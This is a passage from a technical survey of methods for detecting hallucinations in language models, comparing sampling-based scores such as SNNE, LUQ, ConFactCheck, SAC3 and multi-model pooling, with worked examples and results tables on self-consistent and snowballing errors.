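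Suppose two questions each get ten long answers, no two of them equivalent. Every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.6 for the first question and 0.3 for the second. Semantic entropy from cluster counts is 2.30 in both cases. With τ = 1, SNNE is −2.95 for the first set and −2.70 for the second, correctly indicating more uncertainty in the second. The SNNE formula includes similarities between clusters, which semantic entropy leaves out, and similarities within a cluster, which are assumed to be perfect in semantic entropy.

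To prove that SNNE includes semantic entropy from cluster counts, Nguyen and colleagues set f to τ ln(1/n) for two samples in the same cluster and to −∞ for two samples in different clusters. The exponential is then 1/n or 0, so the inner sum is simply the share of samples in the same cluster as sample i. With seven Canberra answers and three Sydney answers, the score is

−(1/10)(7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61,

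which is the semantic entropy. A second version of SNNE weights the samples by their probabilities and includes the likelihood version of semantic entropy in the same way.

A smaller scale factor τ makes the closest matches count more. Suppose that in one set of ten answers, each answer has one exact duplicate and a similarity of 0.25 to the other eight, while in a second set of ten, every pair has a similarity of 1/3. Both sets have the same average similarity, but SNNE gives the set with duplicates a lower uncertainty score, by 0.03 at τ = 1 and by 0.68 at τ = 0.1.

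The table compares SNNE with semantic entropy and two plain averages. The rows for questions give the average AUROC over five question sets. The last two rows give the prediction rejection ratio for Phi-3-mini, with quality measured by BERTScore against a reference text.

| Model and task | Semantic entropy, counts | Degree matrix | Average word overlap | SNNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, questions | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
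| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3-mini, questions | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-mini, summaries | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3-mini, translations | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

SNNE had the highest score in every row, and its lead over semantic entropy was larger for the two newer models, whose answers are longer. On summaries, both plain averages also beat semantic entropy by a wide margin, as we would expect if most summaries each formed their own cluster.

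However, the results don't show that the new formula is better than an average. When τ is large, exp(f/τ) is almost exactly 1 + f/τ, so SNNE ranks questions in nearly the same order as the mean similarity. On summaries, SNNE scored between 0.634 and 0.636 for every τ from 0.1 to 100. At τ = 100 it is in effect an average of ROUGE-L similarities, yet it scored 0.635, while the average word overlap in the table scored 0.58. The formula can't account for that gap, which probably comes from a difference in how the experiment calculated the similarities.

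Nguyen and colleagues also state that SNNE outperforms LUQ-Pair, an average that Zhang and colleagues designed for long text, but their results tables do not include LUQ-Pair. They did not test answers of more than one sentence. For longer answers, they suggest scoring each sentence separately and combining the scores.

### Averaging the support for each claim

Long-text Uncertainty Quantification (LUQ), the method of Zhang and colleagues, already works sentence by sentence:

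1. Generate a main answer and n further samples, and split all of them into sentences.
2. Compare each sentence with each of the other responses. The support score is 1 − P(contradict), with P(contradict) calculated as in SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant.
3. Average the support over a response's sentences, and then over the other responses. The result is the confidence in that response.
4. Average the confidence over all n + 1 responses and subtract it from 1.

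Zhang and colleagues describe LUQ's support score as a probability of entailment, but it gives the same information as SelfCheckGPT's score. The main difference is that SelfCheckGPT scores only the main answer, while LUQ averages over all the responses.

A variant called LUQ-Atomic uses ChatGPT to break each response into short factual claims and scores those instead of sentences. LUQ-Pair still scores sentences, but it compares each one with the sentences of the other response one at a time and takes the highest score. This shortens the texts the entailment model processes but requires many more comparisons.

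Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on biographies that averaged more than 200 words. They measured the factuality of each main answer with FActScore, an automatic tool that splits a text into facts and checks them against Wikipedia. The table gives the correlation between factuality and each warning score, where −1 would be perfect.

| Model | Number of clusters | Degree matrix | SelfCheckGPT, NLI | LUQ | LUQ-Atomic |
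|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.082 | −0.038 | −0.531 | −0.604 | −0.635 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.119 | −0.224 | −0.651 | −0.713 | −0.756 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.530 | −0.644 | −0.845 | −0.851 | −0.872 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | −0.257 | −0.398 | −0.703 | −0.738 | −0.796 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.207 | −0.534 | −0.756 | −0.776 | −0.836 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.200 | −0.583 | −0.668 | −0.718 | −0.757 |

Splitting the answer helped far more than any change of formula did in the earlier comparisons. Every method that splits answers outperformed the degree matrix, which averages over whole answers, with every model. The likelihood version of semantic entropy reached −0.51 to −0.59 on the three open models. Its score still varies when every sample is its own cluster, because the samples have different probabilities.

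Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LUQ-Atomic's lead over LUQ may be partly an artefact, because LUQ-Atomic and FActScore both use ChatGPT to split the text. FActScore seems reliable, since its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgments on 50 passages.

LUQ can identify questions that a model should decline. When GPT-3.5 declined the 15% of biographies with the highest LUQ scores, the average factuality of the rest rose from 68.3% to 75.0%. The other four models improved by 5 to 7 percentage points. Each model needs its own threshold, because average LUQ scores ranged from 0.21 for GPT-4 to 0.62 for Gemini.

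All these scores depend on whether the entailment model can compare a short claim with a long text. *SeSE*, which scores long answers with a graph that links responses to claims, found that BERTScore and a DeBERTa entailment model both did this poorly.

If the comparison gives only a yes or a no, averaging the support for a claim is again a vote. Entropy over the yes and no verdicts would be a bad substitute, because it is 0.50 whether two or eight out of ten samples support the claim, and 0 if none do.

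### Asking questions about each claim

A sample can fail to support a claim because it doesn't mention the subject. Suppose a physicist's biography says she won a prize in 1967, and eight of ten samples don't mention the prize. If silence counts as a lack of support, the inconsistency is 0.8, although no sample contradicts the claim. A detector can avoid this by asking the model directly what year she won the prize.

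In Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 method for long text, a language model breaks the passage into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The model then answers every question several times. The detector clusters these answers and averages the semantic entropy over the questions about the same claim. Clustering works again because the answers are short. They tested the method on biographies written by GPT-4, and it identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

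But the new answers can agree with one another and still contradict the original claim. Suppose the original claim gives 1967 as the year of the prize and all ten new answers give 1968. The entropy of the new answers is 0, and adding the original claim to the set raises it only to 0.30, out of a possible 2.40. The mean inconsistency with the original claim is 1, the highest possible score, so averaging is better here at finding a claim that the model doesn't repeat.

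Asking questions also takes more compute. For a biography with fifty claims, asking one question per claim and sampling ten answers to each requires 500 answers from the language model. Checking the same claims against ten sampled biographies takes 500 comparisons, but a small entailment model can make them.

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, reduce the cost by asking about each fact only once. Their method, ConFactCheck, has four steps:

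1. Find the key facts in each sentence, such as names, dates and numbers, with software that tags named entities.
2. Have a small model write a question about each fact.
3. Have a language model answer each question at low temperature, and have GPT-4.1 mini judge whether the answer matches the original fact. A match scores 0 and a mismatch scores 1.
4. For facts that match, check the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. If a statistical test can't distinguish them from a uniform distribution, treat the fact as a hallucination after all. Average the fact scores in each sentence.

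In their example, a model has written that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. Asked for the years, it answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the detector flags the years but not the team or the competition.

The table compares ConFactCheck with SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant, using the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Dataset | SelfCheckGPT, Llama 3.1 8B | ConFactCheck, Llama 3.1 8B | SelfCheckGPT, Qwen2.5 7B | ConFactCheck, Qwen2.5 7B |
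|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WebQA | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| WikiBio | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

ConFactCheck was competitive on the three question sets but did worse on WikiBio, the only dataset of long texts, where random flagging would score 0.73. A single low-temperature answer can't show how the model's answers vary. The token test partly makes up for this, raising the WebQA score with Llama 3.1 from 0.56 to 0.66, but it requires token probabilities. The choice of facts mattered little, since questions about randomly chosen words did almost as well as questions about named entities.

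On NQ Open with Llama 3.1, ConFactCheck averaged 3.8 model calls and 9.5 seconds per answer, compared with 20 samples and 13.4 seconds for SelfCheckGPT. The number of calls grows with the number of key facts, so a biography with fifty key facts would need about fifty calls. The savings measured on short answers therefore may not carry over to long ones.

### The mean or the maximum over claims

Once each claim has a score, a detector may need one score for the whole answer. Suppose an answer makes five claims. All ten samples support four of them, but only two support the fifth. The inconsistency scores are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, so the mean is 0.16 and the maximum is 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 on the mean would pass the answer, even though one claim is probably false.

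The best summary depends on what the warning is for. If the claim scores are calibrated probabilities of error, the mean is the expected fraction of false claims. The chance that the answer contains at least one false claim is different. If the errors are independent, it is

1 − Πᵢ (1 − dᵢ),

where dᵢ is the inconsistency of claim i.

| Claim scores | Mean | Maximum | Chance of at least one false claim |
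|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 0 and one of 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Fifty of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The mean gives the second answer a higher warning score than the first because the second is expected to contain slightly more false claims, 1 instead of 0.8. The maximum reflects the first answer's weak claim but not the many small risks in the third. The product reflects both, but it is above 0.99 for almost any long answer, so it is of little use for ranking biographies.

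The maximum is also sensitive to noise. Suppose every claim has a true inconsistency of 0.1. With ten samples, a single claim reaches an observed score of 0.4 only about 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the maximum reaches 0.4 for about 6% of answers with five claims and 47% of answers with fifty. A threshold on the maximum must therefore rise with the number of claims, or the detector will flag long answers simply because they contain more claims.

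Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues compare taking the maximum score over claims with taking the mean. The closest evidence is from SelfCheckGPT's single-word variant, where scoring each sentence by its rarest word worked much better than averaging over all its words.

A strict rule can also flag an answer for a detail the user didn't ask about. Gupta and colleagues describe a question about which White House office building used to be called the State, War, and Navy Building. The model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952, when construction ran from 1871 to 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the paragraph, while the benchmark's label counted the answer as correct. Whether this is a false alarm depends on whether the user wanted only the name or planned to publish the paragraph. Software that can mark individual claims can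 flag only the year, without combining the scores.

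## When the model repeats the same wrong answer

Suppose that all ten samples give Sydney as the capital of Australia. They form a single cluster with a share of 1, so the vote share is 1, and pairwise averaging and semantic entropy give

1 − Σ pₖ² = 1 − 1² = 0  and  −Σ pₖ ln pₖ = −1 × ln 1 = 0.

If the main answer is also Sydney, its mean inconsistency with the samples is 0 as well. Ten samples that all give Canberra produce the same scores. Any rule that uses only the agreement between samples therefore gives both answers the lowest possible warning score, and no threshold can separate them.

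More samples help only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. The table shows how often all the samples repeat the same wrong answer when the model gives that answer with a fixed probability.

| Probability of the wrong answer | All 10 samples agree | All 15 agree | All 40 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 4% | 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 46% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 86% | 67% |

Even when one sample in ten differs, the disagreement is weak evidence of an error. The entropy is only 0.33, and correct answers often vary that much too, as they did in Kuhn and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA.

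### How common repeated errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these mistakes self-consistent errors. They identify them as follows:

1. Generate a main answer at temperature 0, and have a language model compare it with the reference answer.
2. If the main answer is wrong, draw 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5.
3. Use an entailment model to compare all sixteen answers with one another.
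4. If all sixteen mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent. Otherwise it is inconsistent.

The number of errors that meet this definition depends on the temperature. Suppose a single token decides the answer, and the model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong token's probability rises to 0.94, and the chance that all 15 samples repeat it rises from 4% to 40%. For some errors that are self-consistent at 0.5, the samples would therefore disagree at 1.

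Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. They used questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. As model size increased, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, but a detector that relies on disagreement misses a larger share of them. If inconsistent errors fall from 40 to 10 per hundred questions and self-consistent errors stay at 5, the self-consistent share of errors rises from 11% to 33%. Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training.

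Reasoning before answering may have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same models with reasoning mode on and off, collecting 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the probability that two independently drawn wrong answers match. This probability is 0.20 when wrong answers are spread evenly over five possibilities, and 0.68 when 80% of them are one answer and 20% are another.

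The effect on voting was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems where varied answers could change the result. But token probabilities may not make up for the lost signal. Althoubi found that, with the same model weights, a high log-probability could indicate a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

### What detectors make of repeated errors

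Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each combination of model and question set. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one test set and all inconsistent errors in the other. Both test sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones.

The researchers tested semantic entropy, average token probability and two other kinds of detector. One asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence. The other is a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled answers to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ and average AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

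| Detector | Llama on SciQ, self-consistent | Llama on SciQ, inconsistent | Average, self-consistent | Average, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

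Semantic entropy scored 0.46, but the way the test set was chosen makes a result near or below 0.5 almost inevitable. If a detector reused the samples used to identify the errors, every wrong answer would have an entropy of exactly 0. No right answer can score lower, so a wrong answer could at best tie with a right one. The AUROC would then be half the fraction of right answers whose samples also agree completely, or 0.45 if 90% of them do.

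Two of the eight semantic entropy scores were slightly above 0.5, possibly because the method used ten samples instead of 15 and fresh samples can include a stray answer. The 0.88 is also partly due to selection, because every error in that test set had shown some disagreement.

The two figures still help estimate how well a detector will do on a mixture of errors. If the right answers are the same in both tests, the overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of error is. Semantic entropy would score about 0.75 if 30% of the errors were self-consistent, and about 0.63 if 60% were. A detector's overall score can therefore fall as models improve, even if it handles each kind of error as well as before, because a larger share of the remaining errors may be self-consistent.

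The other rows are more informative about repeated errors, because the model's verdict and the probes weren't used to choose the errors. Both still did worse on the self-consistent ones, so these errors are harder to detect in general, not only by comparing samples. But the probes stayed well above chance, so a model's internal state contains some information about whether an answer is right that its samples don't reveal, though using it requires access to that state.

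### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to another, because each new token depends on the text so far. Researchers call this snowballing. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured it in four Qwen3 models, using answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) made an unsupported claim 74% of the time after a supported one and 80% of the time after an unsupported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 29% and 50%. The larger model made unsupported claims less often, but its rate rose by 21 percentage points after an unsupported claim, compared with 6 for the smallest model.

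Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy detects the later claims as well as the first. The models answered prompts on 401 topics, with 25 samples per prompt at temperature 1. Claude checked the claims by searching the web. For each unsupported claim, an entailment model sorted the samples into those that implied it, those that contradicted it and those that did neither. The score was the entropy of this three-way split, which can't exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

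| Model | Entropy, first unsupported claim | Entropy, unsupported claims directly after it | Difference | First claims | Later claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −34% | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% | 650 | 1,448 |

The later claims were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones, but their warning scores were about 30% lower.

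Chakrabarti explains this by comparing the model with a stronger one, called the oracle. For a possible next token x, let

δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x),

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the oracle's. The variance of δ measures how unevenly the two models disagree across the tokens that the first one might choose. Just after the first unsupported claim begins, the model's own token entropy loses half of its rise in less than one token, while the standard deviation of δ takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens. The model soon looks confident again, although the oracle still disagrees with it.

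Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT depend only on p_M, so they can't calculate the variance of δ, though their scores could still be correlated with it. The experiment compares false claims only with other false claims. If entropy falls just as much for true claims later in an answer, the ranking of true and false claims may hardly change. Chakrabarti leaves a direct comparison of detectors to later work and notes that humans still need to check the labels.

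The low scores might also come from samples that don't mention the claim. An entropy of 0.167 is about what a split of 24 to 1 gives, so for a typical later claim nearly all the samples are in the same group. Those samples might repeat the claim, or they might not mention it. An invented detail about an invented prize is unlikely to appear in a sample that never mentions the prize. If all 25 samples are neutral, the entropy is 0, but so is the support for the claim, and a detector that averages support would give its highest warning. The results are therefore clear evidence against this version of semantic entropy for long answers, but weaker evidence against sampling-based detectors in general.

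In a separate experiment, Chakrabarti used the oracle to reduce the variance of δ while the model was writing. This lowered the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models, although four of the tests used only about twenty answers each. The method requires a stronger model at every step, so it is a test of the explanation rather than a practical detector.

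### Rephrasing the question

If the samples all agree, a detector needs different samples, and the cheapest way to get them is to ask the same question in other words. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, found that ChatGPT repeatedly denied that 3691 is a prime number, once claiming that it is divisible by 7 and 13. When they asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it correctly said yes. Their method has four steps:

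1. Ask a language model for ten questions with the same meaning as the original, and remove any that fail a second check of their meaning.
2. Generate one answer to each new question.
3. Ask a language model whether each new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original question and answer. A match scores 0 and a mismatch scores 1.
4. Average the ten scores.

The third step compares question-answer pairs, not just answers, because rewording a question can reverse the correct answer. For example, answering "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with answering "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?"

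A second version of the method puts the rephrased questions to another model, and a third combines the first two. The other model in these tests was Guanaco, an open model with 33 billion parameters. The table compares these versions with ordinary sampling from GPT-3.5. The first two rows show how many errors each method flagged in sets containing only wrong answers, and the last two give AUROCs. The senator questions ask whether a US state ever had a senator who attended a particular college.

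| Questions | Ordinary samples | Rephrased questions | Rephrased, second model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers, errors flagged | 48% | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| Senators, errors flagged | 30% | 97% | 46% | 86% |
| HotpotQA, AUROC | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| NQ Open, AUROC | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.727 | 0.772 |

Guanaco did badly on the senator questions because it refused to answer many of them. A second model is useful only if it has learned enough about the subject to answer.

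The first two rows make rephrasing look better than it probably is. Every number in the prime-number set is prime, and the right answer to every senator question is "no". If a new wording makes the model more likely to say that a number is prime, the detector will flag every wrong answer, even if the model can't tell primes from other numbers. The gains of about 0.07 on HotpotQA and NQ Open are a better guide to ordinary questions.

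Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, combine rephrasing with semantic entropy. They generate three paraphrases of the question, sample eight answers to each at a temperature of 0.8, and calculate the entropy of all 24 answers together. If the model answers Sydney to one paraphrase and Canberra to the other two, the answers split eight to sixteen and the entropy is 0.64. The entropy would be 0 if every answer came from the paraphrase that leads to Sydney.

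They also replaced the clustering method with one that uses exact matches, embeddings and an entailment model, and then adjusts borderline pairs. Their results show the effect of each change separately. Each cell gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B, then for Qwen3 14B.

| Method | SQuAD with the source text | SQuAD without it | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary semantic entropy | 0.614 / 0.533 | 0.766 / 0.669 | 0.828 / 0.817 |
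| Paraphrases only | 0.547 / 0.575 | 0.751 / 0.633 | 0.840 / 0.829 |
| New clustering only | 0.730 / 0.706 | 0.800 / 0.701 | 0.870 / 0.833 |
| Both | 0.711 / 0.705 | 0.806 / 0.754 | 0.871 / 0.887 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the AUROC in three of the six tests, with an average change of −0.01. The new clustering alone raised it in all six, by an average of 0.07. Adding paraphrases to the new clustering raised it by another 0.05 for Qwen3 in the two tests without a source text, but elsewhere made little difference or lowered it slightly. These scores cover all errors, so paraphrasing may still have helped detect repeated ones. Paraphrasing can also make the model less consistent on questions it would otherwise get right, which increases false alarms.

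Rephrasing can only expose an error that depends on the wording. *Rethinking Hallucinations* distinguishes errors that change with the prompt from errors that persist across prompts. In one example from a medical benchmark, the base version of Llama 3 8B and the version trained to follow instructions made the same mistake, but only the second repeated it consistently. If a model has learned something false, it will probably give the same wrong answer however the user asks.

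Adding information to the prompt changes the samples too, but it can make detection harder. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. Most uncertainty scores became less reliable when the prompt included documents. Uncertainty should rise, for example, when the model gives an answer that a document in the prompt contradicts, but existing scores often failed to meet this and similar conditions.

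### Pooling answers from several models

Another way to get different samples is to draw them from different models. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, divide a fixed number of samples equally among the members of a team and put all the answers into one set of clusters. If N is the total number of samples and n(m, k) is the number from model m in cluster k, the share of that cluster is

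pₖ = (1/N) Σₘ n(m, k).

The answer comes from the largest cluster, and the entropy of the cluster shares is the warning score. Here is how 40 samples could split if each model always gives the same answer.

| Team | Sydney–Canberra | Winner | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model that says Sydney | 40–0 | Sydney | 0 |
| One that says Sydney, one that says Canberra | 20–20 | Tie | 0.69 |
| One that says Sydney, three that say Canberra | 10–30 | Canberra | 0.56 |
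| Three that say Sydney, one that says Canberra | 30–10 | Sydney | 0.56 |

Pooling makes the repeated error visible in all three teams. But it gives the third team's correct answer the same warning as the fourth team's wrong one, so one model's mistake can cause a false alarm. In the fourth team, the only model with the right answer is outvoted. Till and colleagues note that this can happen on specialist topics and suggest giving more weight to models that are known to be strong or are more confident.

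The experiments used teams drawn from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. The 11 tasks covered maths, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Every answer was a number or a multiple-choice option, so a program could compare them without an entailment model. The models reasoned step by step at a temperature of 0.5, and each team had about 40 samples per question.

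Till and colleagues compared each team with its best single member, which received all the samples. This is a demanding standard because users often don't know in advance which member is best. They measured each model's strength on ten separate subjects. They called a team "strong" if its average score was at least 70%, and "well-matched" if its scores had a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

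| Teams | Number of teams | Change in accuracy | Change in AUROC | Teams with a better AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well matched | 586 | +1.33% | +1.84% | 92% |
| Strong | 1,580 | +1.43% | +1.17% | 81% |
| Well matched | 928 | +1.24% | +0.87% | 68% |
| Random | 1,000 | +0.22% | −4.03% | 8% |

The changes are relative, so a 1.84% increase would raise an AUROC of 0.750 to about 0.764. The gain is small, but it needs no extra samples and can reduce the cost if some members are cheaper than the best one. Strong and well-matched teams gained 5.63% over their median member. The 92% is weaker evidence than it would be if the 586 teams were independent, because they all draw on the same 15 models and many share members.

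Random teams did worse than their best member in 92% of cases. Weak models often disagree even when the majority is right, which raises the entropy of correct answers. Complete agreement in such a team is still valuable, however. In one weak team that Till and colleagues examined, low-entropy answers were more reliable than those from the best member alone, even though the team's overall AUROC was lower (0.66 versus 0.69). The team might therefore suit a user who wants a small set of very safe answers, while the single model is better for ranking all answers.

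Strong teams gain more even though they have stronger members to beat. Till and colleagues suggest that this is because strong models make fewer random guesses and therefore repeat their mistakes more consistently. Answers sampled from a single strong model would then give a weaker warning of hallucination, so the other members could add more. This explanation agrees with the counts of self-consistent errors in larger models, but the experiment did not score repeated errors separately, so it doesn't test it directly.

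### Errors that models share

As with Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters helps much less when they make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Pooling samples from these two models would therefore reveal some disagreement on about nine out of ten of Qwen's self-consistent errors.

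The larger model was not necessarily right in the other 90.4% of cases. It may have made a different mistake, or given the same wrong answer in most but not all of its samples. The two models also differ in size and developer, and more similar models might share more errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit in which confident errors recurred across models from different providers, so agreement between different companies' models doesn't prove that an answer is correct either.

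Tan and colleagues also use a second model without drawing any samples from it. Their cross-model probe gives the question and the first model's answer to the second model, reads the second model's internal state and trains a probe on it. The final warning score combines this probe with one for the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first probe + λ × second probe,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that they choose using labelled answers. The second model only has to read the finished answer once, which is much cheaper than generating ten or twenty more.

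On self-consistent errors, the cross-model probe raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different sets. The gain depended on the second model, as the next table shows for self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, where the probe on that model alone reached 0.825.

| Second model | Second probe alone | Both probes | Best λ |
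|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

Among second models of similar size, the one from a different family helped slightly more, as we would expect if related models share more errors. But size made a bigger difference. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weight for the first model's probe was 0, so the larger model was in effect checking the answer alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the second model's greater knowledge rather than from combining two different models.
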